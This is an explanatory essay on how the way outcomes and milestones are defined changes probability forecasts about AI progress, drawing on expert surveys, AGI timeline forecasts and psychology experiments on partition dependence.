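# How probability forecasts about AI depend on the way outcomes are defined

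## What an outcome space is, and three ways it can change a forecast

A probability forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) assigns a probability to a statement about the technology's future. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI systems will match human remote workers by 2030, or a 60% chance that the best model will pass a certain test next year. Researchers, governments, companies and forecasting tournaments produce such forecasts, which others use to plan research, spending and law. Before anyone can give a probability, someone has to decide what counts as the event, what could happen instead, and what units to measure it in. Two forecasters with the same beliefs about AI can publish different probabilities because these decisions were made differently for each forecast. Sometimes one of them has made a mistake, but readers can't tell from the probabilities alone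 whether that is the case.

### Events, lists and scales

The outcome space of a forecast is the set of possibilities over which the forecaster spreads probability. Probability theorists usually call it the sample space. An event is a subset of it, as Psillos and Stergiou explain in *Probability and Induction* (2024). For one roll of a die, the outcome space has six members, and the event "an even number" contains three of them.

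The future of AI does not come already divided into distinct outcomes, so someone has to divide it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes one way of doing this, developed by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, which groups scenarios for 2030 into four classes. Progress may stall, with capabilities staying roughly where they were in 2025. It may slow, with AI systems serving as useful assistants. It may continue, so that AI systems complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month. Or it may accelerate until AI systems match or surpass people in cognitive work generally.

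These descriptions are broad and vague. To assign probabilities to them, a forecaster needs a partition, which divides the outcome space into alternatives so that exactly one must come true. This requires agreed boundaries (how much slower counts as "slow"?) and a fifth entry, "something else", for futures that fit none of the four, such as a treaty that takes the strongest systems out of use. Philosophers call this entry the catch-all. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) credits the name to Abner Shimony's 1970 work.

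Many published scenario sets are not partitions. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". The office warns that they are not mutually exclusive, since the real future will mix elements of several or pass from one into another. It also does not present them as exhaustive, and it declines to estimate their likelihoods. Because the scenarios can overlap and may leave out other outcomes, a forecaster who assigns probabilities to the five has no reason to make them add up to 100%.

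A forecaster refines a partition by splitting alternatives into smaller ones and coarsens it by merging them. The probability of a merged alternative is the sum of the probabilities of its parts, but merging can discard information that matters to a decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager choosing between old software and a new version. An expert thinks the old system has a 5% chance of exceeding its target, 65% of meeting it, 25% of a minor failure and 5% of a major one. For the new system the figures are 45%, 30%, 5% and 20%. If the four outcomes are worth 10, 9, 5 and 0 to the manager, the old system has an expected value of 7.60 and the new one 7.45, so the manager should keep the old one. Merging the outcomes into success and failure gives the old system a 70% chance of success and the new one 75%. A manager who saw only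 these merged figures, and assumed an even split within each category, would calculate expected values of 7.40 and 7.75 and switch, without knowing that the new system's failures are mostly major ones.

Many outcomes also need a scale, or parameterisation, which is the variable used to express them. A common one for AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The Government Office for Science reports that the horizon for software tasks, at about 50% success, rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a rise of 716 minutes, or about seven and a half doublings. A forecaster who divides future time horizons into equal steps of minutes will get a very different list of outcomes from one who divides them into equal doublings.

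### Why splitting the alternatives should leave a fixed event alone

The simplest partition of the OECD example has two outcomes: progress accelerates by 2030 (A) or it does not (N). Suppose a forecaster gives A 10% and N 90%. If someone then splits N into four alternatives (progress continues, slows, stalls, or does something else), what should happen to the 10%?

Nothing should. The standard rules of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out, include finite additivity: if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Applied repeatedly to the four pieces of N, the rule gives

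P(continues) + P(slows) + P(stalls) + P(something else) = P(N) = 0.9

and since A and N between them cover the whole outcome space, P(A) = 1 − P(N) = 0.1, as before. The forecaster may divide the 90% in any way at all. A is the same set of possibilities that it was before the split, and a probability function assigns one number to each set. Agreement with these rules is what forecasters mean by coherence.

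The figures below are invented, to show what a breach looks like.

| State of progress in 2030 | Two-way list | Five-way list, coherent with it | Five-way list, incoherent with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Continues | 90% for everything else together | 55% | 20% |
| Slows | | 28% | 20% |
| Stalls | | 2% | 20% |
| Something else | | 5% | 20% |

Every column adds up to 100%, so the usual check that a forecast's percentages sum correctly will not catch the problem. The last column is fine by itself and contradicts only the forecaster's own earlier answer. It is also a poor forecast because the stall was supposed to begin after 2025, yet the time horizon rose from 2.5 hours by then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to 12 hours in February 2026. This second fault is a matter of knowledge about AI, since a forecaster could put the whole 90% on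 a stall and still be coherent.

The argument covers splitting and merging only. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refinement from expansion, where a person becomes aware of a possibility that nothing on their list covered. In their example, a tenant has considered that the rent may or may not go up, and then realises that the landlord might sell the flat. The sale is not part of either alternative. A forecaster would be in the same position if they had spread 100% over the four OECD classes, with no catch-all, and then thought of a worldwide halt to AI development. The probability of a halt would have to come from the existing classes, and some of it may rightly come from "accelerates". If the list had included a catch-all from the start, the halt would have been part of it, and naming the halt would have split the catch-all.

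A coherent forecaster can also change their mind. If the longer list reminds them of a chip shortage they had forgotten, they may reasonably revise the 10%. They should then give the revised figure on the two-way list too.

### Three reasons a number moves anyway

In practice, probabilities change when someone rewrites the question or the list of outcomes. There are at least three explanations for this, and they call for different responses, but people who notice the change tend to consider only one, usually bias.

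Sometimes a change in definition changes the event being forecast. One example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the full range of human abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that "all tasks at human expert level" is a coherent definition even though AI is much better at some tasks than at others, and that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains might be very close to that standard or very far from it. A forecaster could therefore consistently give 60% to "AI beats people in 80% of domains by 2030" and 25% to "AI reaches expert level in every domain by 2030". Changing the success rate in a time horizon also changes the event. In 2025 the best systems managed tasks of 2.5 hours at 50% success but only about 20 to 30 minutes at 80%, so a four-hour horizon at 50% success is a quite different milestone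 from a four-hour horizon at 80%.

If forecasts differ because the two wordings define the outcome differently, the gap should remain when one person sees both wordings side by side, because that person will defend both numbers. The gap should shrink when everyone answers under the same written criteria. If one event includes the other, careful forecasters should never rate the narrower one as more likely.

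The number of listed outcomes can also change a forecast when the forecaster knows little about the subject. Someone who knows nothing about AI companies may well say 50% when asked whether a particular one will have the top-ranked model next June, but 10% when given ten companies to choose from. Both answers start from the ignorance prior, which follows the principle of indifference and gives every listed alternative equal probability. If the list contains only A and not-A, A gets one half whatever it is. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) gives the example of tomorrow's sunrise. The error is to treat "not-A" as a single indivisible possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a complaint that Fine made in 1973: someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is just as ignorant about their subdivisions, yet an even split over the alternatives gives different probabilities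 from an even split over the subdivisions.

If respondents split probability evenly among the options, their answers would cluster at 50%, 20% or 10%, depending on whether there are two, five or ten options, whatever the subject. One way to test for this is to swap the names. If a company gets 10% and so does any company put in its place, the respondents are counting options. The pattern should fade when they are given relevant information. It would be wrong to read a cluster at 50% as a shared belief that the chances are even.

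The remaining possibility is that the forecaster has relevant knowledge, but the way the outcomes are listed still shifts the answer. Suppose someone's considered view is that accelerating progress has a 10% chance, but their stated answer gives one fifth of the weight to an even split and four fifths to that view. They will say 18% on the two-way list (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%) and 12% on the five-way list, even though the event and the evidence are the same. This is called partition dependence, and *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* links it to people starting from the ignorance prior and adjusting too little.

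In this case, swapping the names of the options would change the forecasts, because respondents do distinguish between them. But their probabilities would be too close to an even split and would change with the length of the list. Researchers can test for this by giving two randomly chosen groups different lists but identical criteria for the event. Someone who answered with both lists and saw their two answers together would presumably want to withdraw at least one.

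These causes can be confused with one another, most easily when outcomes are worded vaguely. If the options are "stalls", "slow" and "rapid", a reader may take "rapid" to cover anything brisk. If "explosive" is added to the list, the reader may take "rapid" to cover a narrower range. An experimenter who sees the probability of "rapid progress" fall might report that the respondents' judgment was swayed, when they had reasonably understood the event differently. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated ambiguity from the other explanations they tested for a related effect, and anyone comparing AI forecasts needs to do the same. The remedy is to operationalise the vague outcome, which means defining it precisely enough to judge whether it has happened.

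With such definitions, we can check whether two forecasts could resolve differently, which settles a good deal without any appeal to psychology. "80% of domains" can come true while "every domain" does not, so 60% for the first and 25% for the second may both have been good forecasts. The 18% and 12% forecasts must resolve the same way, so one of them will turn out to have been closer.

A proper scoring rule scores a forecast against the observed result so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Someone has to specify the outcomes before scoring can start, and Hudson and colleagues observe that there is no best practice for choosing them.

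### Outcomes with and without a complete list

How much these effects can change a forecast depends on the kind of outcome. A finite evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule for the answers, so every possible result is known in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a set of 170 research and software tasks that researchers built to study the time horizon. If an examiner marked each task only as passed or failed, the number of passes could take 171 values, from 0 to 170. A forecaster could still group those values badly or be swayed by the grouping, but nobody would later discover another possible value.

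An open-ended outcome, such as "AI causes a catastrophe", is one whose possible forms nobody can list beforehand. Catastrophe and no catastrophe form a partition once someone has defined "catastrophe", but a forecaster who estimates the probability of catastrophe by adding up the ways it could happen may leave some out. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a conservationist who releases a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She has considered that the moth may or may not eat the cactus, but it has not occurred to her that the moth might become a pest itself.

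## Wording the event: how the definition of a milestone moves the date

"AI that matches people" can mean many things, so forecasters have to define it before they can estimate a date. Two definitions that look nearly the same can produce dates decades apart. The best evidence comes from three surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The group invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues; 738 took part in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

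### Every task, or every occupation

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked survey respondents when human-level AI would arrive, using two definitions. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". Both groups were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

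In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
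| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap was already there at the 10% level, where the 2023 dates were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

The forecasts of 2047 and 2116 are too old to quote as what researchers think in late 2026. They come from the 2023 round, the latest that Grace and colleagues report. Respondents answered in October 2023, when the time horizon for software tasks was still only minutes. The gap between the columns is more interesting, because it appeared in all three rounds and runs in the wrong direction.

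### The implication test

An occupation is either one large task or a bundle of smaller ones. The survey's definition of full automation uses "carry out the task" to mean doing an occupation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see how any occupation could be left over. It is less certain that machines able to do every occupation could also do every task, since people do many things that are not part of any job. So if the two milestones arrive at different times, the automation of all occupations should come first.

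This is a case of a general rule. Suppose that one event, A, entails another, B. In every future where A has happened by some year, B has happened by then too, and therefore

P(A by year t) ≤ P(B by year t), for every t

If reaching milestone A means that milestone B has also been reached, a coherent forecaster's median date for B, the year by which they give it a 50% chance, cannot be later than their median date for A. The 2023 answers violate this rule when A is "every task" and B is "all occupations", because the median date is 2047 for A and 2116 for B.

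*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) explains that the two questions went to different people, so the results can't show that any individual was inconsistent. But averaging alone could not have produced the inconsistency. If every researcher's probability for occupations had been at least as high as their probability for tasks in each year, the averages would have kept that order. If the two groups were alike, then at least some of these researchers would have given inconsistent answers to both questions, or they understood the questions in a way that means the tasks milestone doesn't entail the occupations milestone.

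The exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the 2116 date rests partly on extending fitted curves. About half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, mostly no more than 50 years ahead, while 2116 was 93 years away. Asking about fixed years also produces later dates, whatever the milestone. The extrapolation doesn't cast doubt on the gap's existence, because the ten-year difference at the 10% level falls well inside the range these respondents were asked about.

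Applying the test to published forecasts requires checking that A entails B under the written definitions, and that both numbers come from the same forecaster (or comparable groups), at the same time and under the same assumptions. If the numbers come from two different forecasters, a failure may only mean that the forecasters disagree. The test is also easy to pass, since someone who gives every milestone a 1% chance passes it.

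### Rival explanations of the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the difference. If both questions refer to the same event, they say, the difference would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that how the question was presented changed the answer. They also suggest that respondents may have seen tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the survey's designers did.

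Respondents may have been forecasting two different events. "Task" may suggest something short and well specified, while "occupation" suggests a whole job, with customers, colleagues, judgment calls and blame when things go wrong. Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean mental work only, in which case robotics would account for the extra decades. The survey gives some reason to doubt this, because its list of 39 specific tasks included folding laundry and wiring a house, though each respondent saw only four of them. Or the phrase "full automation of labor" may have led people to imagine an economy in which employers had actually dismissed their workers, despite the instruction about feasibility.

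Another difference is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Anyone who feared a war or a collapse of research funding therefore had a reason to give occupations a later date. Suppose the forecast for tasks was 30% in 2037, between its 10% in 2027 and its 50% in 2047. The forecast for occupations in 2037 was 10%. For fear of disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents must have put the chance of undisturbed science until 2037 at no more than one in three, because 0.3 multiplied by anything larger would exceed 0.1. It seems unlikely that the average AI researcher was that pessimistic, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

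The earlier questions may also explain the gap. People in the occupations group first gave dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and gave a date for that too. All occupations cannot be automatable until the last one is, so this group had already thought about the kind of job that determines the answer. Nobody asked the tasks group to think of the hardest task. If this difference produced the gap, the later date may be the better considered of the two.

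The survey's design cannot separate these explanations, because three things varied together. Everyone who read about tasks also read the assumption about science and skipped the questions on single jobs, while everyone who read about occupations answered those questions and never saw the assumption. To separate the causes, an experimenter would have to vary the wording, the assumption and the preceding questions independently, which would take eight versions of the survey. The 2,488 answers collected in 2023 would have given about 310 people per version, probably enough to explain a gap of roughly this size. A cheaper study would show both questions to the same few dozen researchers and ask them to explain their two dates.

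### A median with a condition attached

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a more recent attempt to forecast when AGI will arrive, and it defines AGI more carefully. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round of questions from April and May 2026. It reports that most experts expect AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur ...".

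The panelists answered two questions about AGI. The first was how likely it is to arrive before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. The second was what year it would arrive, assuming it does so before 2100. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The unconditional probability of AGI by a given year is the conditional probability multiplied by the probability of the condition. The condition holds in 80% of futures, so a 50% chance by 2050 within those futures is a 40% chance overall. Likewise, 25% by 2039 becomes 20%, and 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. The unconditional median is the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts it at about 2057. Reporting the conditional median as "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore gives a date about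 seven years too early, even though the definition of AGI hasn't changed.

The calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's answers, but the expert who gave the median probability for "before 2100" may not be the one who gave the median year. The median of a product also does not generally equal the product of the medians, so an exact figure would require the individual answers. Superforecasters gave an 80% probability for "before 2100" and a conditional median of 2047, so on the same reading their unconditional date must also be later than 2047.

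It is unclear what the panel means by AGI, because the institute's post gives two definitions. The main text describes a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead defines AGI's arrival as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".

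The text and the footnote define different events. A system that beat nine professionals out of ten in every office job but lost to the very best would meet the text's definition but not the footnote's. A system that beat the very best at most tasks, but was hopeless in one occupation or cost 20 times as much as a person, would meet only the footnote's definition. Since neither event entails the other, the implication test doesn't establish which should come first. The footnote is probably a loose paraphrase, as only the version in the text has the thresholds that a judge would need. Even so, a reader who saw the footnote first would misunderstand what 2050 refers to.

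The event also depends on a vote, and occurs when more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. This avoids having to test a system in every occupation, but the date then includes the time it takes to persuade the panel, and a system that a company keeps private doesn't count.

The same panel forecast a much earlier date for a more modest milestone. The median expert expected an AI system to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2030, about two decades before the panel's date for AGI. A system that met LEAP's definition of AGI could almost certainly complete those tasks, so the two forecasts pass the implication test.

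### Milestones in AI research itself

Many forecasters now prefer to predict when AI research will be automated, because they expect that to speed up everything that follows. This has not made their forecasts easier to compare.

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. He warned that these guesses were unstable. A month later, in *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least 60% to "no-human-involved" AI research by the same date. Clark may be twice as confident as Greenblatt about the same event, or they may be forecasting different events.

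In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) imagines removing all the humans from a field of work and asks what would happen to its output. At *adequacy*, the AI systems could still make some progress, however slow and clumsy. At *parity*, removing the humans would reduce output less than removing the AI systems would. At *supremacy*, output would rise without the humans, as it would in chess, where a human partner only slows a computer down.

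Supremacy implies parity, and parity implies adequacy. At supremacy, removing the humans does no damage and removing the machines does a lot, so parity holds. At parity, removing the humans does less damage than removing the machines. Since removing the machines can at worst stop the work completely, removing the humans can't stop it completely, so adequacy holds. A coherent forecaster must therefore date adequacy no later than parity, and parity no later than supremacy, but the definitions don't limit how far apart the dates can be.

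Clark describes a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Taken literally, that could include a system at adequacy that needs a decade to build the successor. Clark also writes of research being automated "end-to-end", which suggests something stronger. Greenblatt's "full automation" seems nearer to parity. One person could consistently give 60% to the weak reading of Clark's milestone and 30% to parity, so the two published numbers don't show that Clark and Greenblatt disagree, though they may well.

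Greenblatt's other dates also depend on how broad the milestone is. A comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), apparently by Greenblatt, gives a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research and a 25% chance by mid-2028, which is consistent with the figure of just under 30% by the end of 2028. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a second-hand summary of Greenblatt's post, lists the same median for parity in AI research and late 2034 for a broader milestone, parity across the "AI stack" and in conflict. If the broader milestone includes AI research, the dates are consistent, because it can't be reached before parity in AI research.

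The most dramatic forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, date two milestones:

| Milestone | Rough definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
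| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |

An AI system that beats top experts at virtually everything would presumably beat them at AI research too. So any author who gives a 65% chance of AI beating experts at virtually everything before 2028 has to give at least a 65% chance of it beating them at AI research by then. The published figures are consistent with this.

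The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI is less consistent than it appears in the table. Elsewhere, the same post defines it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The group's April update defined it as an AI "at least as good as" top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI could automate a job without outperforming the best worker, and "virtually all" allows some exceptions, unlike "all".

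Readers who follow the group's forecasts from post to post can also mistake one milestone for another. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave dates for an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The November forecast of 2027 was for AI researchers rather than coders, so the proper comparison is with Kokotajlo's August forecast, which gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

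That shift of a year or more came mostly from evidence. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

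The November forecasts are also conditional on nobody deliberately and substantially slowing AI development. The group had been vague about this until August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged that its supporting documents implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of the authors had been assuming the opposite. All the group's forecasts since then have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption could make a large difference. Someone who gives a milestone a 50% chance under it, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule the milestone out, should give it 35% overall. The November post also calls for a pause, which would break the assumption behind its forecasts.

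### When a difference in wording is no excuse

Forecasters who disagree about a date often suspect that they have defined the milestone differently. The implication test can sometimes rule out this explanation. Different definitions can account for the gap if the harder milestone has the later date, but if it has the earlier date, the forecasters must disagree about something else.

In April, Cotra thought AI research might reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years after that, so around 2030. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than parity, because a company that prefers its AI systems to the best human researchers in the world will also prefer them to its own staff. Yet Lifland and colleagues expected it in 2027. If anything, their harder definition widens the gap between the forecasts. The gap comes from seven months of evidence, the assumption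 about slowdowns, and perhaps a real disagreement about how fast AI improves.

LEAP and the AI Futures Project are even further apart. By the calculation above, LEAP's median expert gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, while the AI Futures Project gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance before 2028. Top-Expert-Dominating AI demands more ability, since LEAP's definition requires only better work than the 90th percentile professional. LEAP does add conditions on price, commercial release and the panel's agreement, and it doesn't assume that development goes at full speed. These differences could explain some years of delay, but it is hard to see how they could explain more than a decade, so most of the gap must come from different beliefs about AI. Part of that disagreement may exist because the panel's experts answered without having read METR's report, which could have changed their forecasts.

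Sometimes two people use the same milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability that the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". This differs slightly from the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, and because the milestone is the same, the difference is a real disagreement. Mowshowitz also lists six different end points that people have in mind when they talk about AI "timelines", including the first system with some particular ability, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone.

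### Whether definitions drift apart as the goal gets closer

Cotra argues that the nearer people think they are to powerful AI, the more precisely they need to define it. For someone who expects it within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast. If adequacy is two years away and parity four, for example, choosing parity doubles the wait. The same two-year gap would matter little if the milestones were 50 and 52 years away.

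*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point using the example of a holiday in New York. People who live far away can agree to go without settling what counts as a holiday in New York, since they all need to travel in the same direction. That question comes up when they get close. The essay's title goes further than Cotra does, treating disagreement over definitions as evidence that AGI is near.

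In Cotra's example, the time between the milestones stays the same and only looks longer beside a shorter wait. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, gives a reason the time itself could be longer than people used to expect. AI's abilities are very uneven, so it may meet one definition of AGI years before another. If it had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the common definitions at about the same time. Toner notes that in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still think it is a decade or more away.

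Others think the concept of AGI has never been clear, whether AGI seemed near or far. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, wrote that AI researchers hotly debated what AGI meant and whether it meant anything coherent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of AGI has mired the field in controversy when it was supposed to give researchers a shared goal. A reader who replied to the LessWrong essay went furthest, claiming that an underspecified hypothesis has no valid probability. If the concept has always been unclear, disagreement over definitions is weak evidence of how close AGI is, because people would disagree anyway.

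The surveys by Grace and colleagues bear on this dispute, though they were not designed for that purpose. In 2016, when researchers thought human-level AI was 45 years off, forecasts under the two definitions were already 75 years apart, so vagueness does not matter only when the milestone is near. The gap then rose to 104 years in 2022 and fell to 69 in 2023, with no clear trend. But the wait for all occupations grew from 2.7 times the wait for all tasks in 2016 to 3.7 times in 2022 and 3.9 times in 2023. Cotra's argument would predict this increase, though three data points from questions that differed in more than their definitions are weak evidence.

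How long the gaps last depends largely on whether automated AI research speeds up everything else. Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all digital work, because it could be used to build better AI. On that view, the harder definitions would be met in rapid succession, and disputes about them would soon end. If faster research does not remove the remaining obstacles, such as a shortage of data from the physical world, the gaps could last for many years.

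AGI has become almost impossible to forecast without a definition. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, Musser reports that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacks essential abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced its arrival in 2023, arguing that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who helped to establish the field, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. The probability of "AGI by 2030" is 100% on Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, while the median expert's figure is below 20% on LEAP's.

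## How people divide probability among the options they are shown

A coherent forecaster gives an event the same probability no matter how the alternatives are divided. Psychologists have tested since the 1970s whether people do this, mostly with questions about cars, weather, jobs and share prices. People often change their probability when the alternatives are divided differently, but the size of the change varies too much between questions for a single figure to describe it.

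### Causes missing from the list

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed college students a diagram, called a fault tree, that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch, and the researchers warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

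Deleting the ignition system from a diagram doesn't make ignition systems more reliable. Students with a shorter tree should therefore have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief (29 students) | Tree without battery, fuel and engine (26 students) |
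|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | |
| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

When a fault tree for a car that won't start left out the starting system, ignition and mischief, people should have assigned another 39 percentage points to "all other problems". They added only about 6, and most of the rest went to the battery and the fuel system. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. People who estimate the chance of a disaster by listing the ways it could happen may therefore underestimate it if their list is incomplete.

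The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those shown the shortened tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%, compared with the 44.1% implied by the answers of those shown the full tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability into the catch-all, compared with only 16% for students shown the same tree. But the test included only 29 mechanics, so the comparison is rough.

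Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Russo and Kolzow suspected that ambiguity may also have contributed, because a student who saw no branch for ignition might have counted some ignition faults under "battery".

The original paper, *Fault trees*, also reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it into two. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. So whether a cause has its own line to fill in seems to matter more than how fully the diagram describes it.

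### Why naming the parts raises the total

Tversky and Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. The judged probability of a description is its share of the total:

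P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + …)

where s(A) is the support for A, and B and so on are the other descriptions on the list. The theory assumes that the parts of an event, named separately, have at least as much support between them as the whole has under a single name.

If "battery" has a support of 3 and "something else" has 6, the battery gets a probability of 3/9, or 33%. If someone replaces "something else" with "fuel", "ignition" and "any other cause", the three may have a combined support of 9, because the names remind people of faults they had overlooked. The battery's probability then falls to 3/12, or 25%, although nobody has new information about the battery.

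The same thing can happen with money at stake. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) cites an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which many people would pay more for insurance covering hospital treatment for "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering it for "any reason", even though the second policy covers everything the first does.

Naming the parts of an outcome can also lower the probability people give it. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a 2004 experiment in which people judged the probability of death from disease. When the question listed pneumonia, an unlikely cause, followed by diabetes, cirrhosis and other diseases, people gave a lower probability than when it mentioned only "disease". This contradicts support theory. Presumably people focused on the unlikely example. If so, a questionnaire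 that illustrates "AI causes a catastrophe" with a far-fetched scenario could lower the estimates it collects.

Support theory also predicts that the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite will add up to 100%, and that totals will differ from 100% only when there are three or more alternatives. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% for two alternatives. But a large replication, described below, found that the prediction is roughly right for many questions.

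### One chance in two, or one in seven

The shift may occur simply because people lean toward an even split among the possibilities a question suggests, rather than because the question reminds them of things they had forgotten. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but an even split gives Sunday 1/2 under the first wording, which suggests two possibilities (Sunday or not Sunday), and 1/7 under the second, which suggests seven.

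Fox and Rottenstreich asked three questions of this kind, about the weather, a lacrosse league and the stock market. People answered one half 19% of the time with the yes-or-no wordings and 8% of the time with the which-one wordings. Their answers matched an even split over all the days, teams or companies 19% of the time with the yes-or-no wordings and 49% of the time with the which-one wordings.

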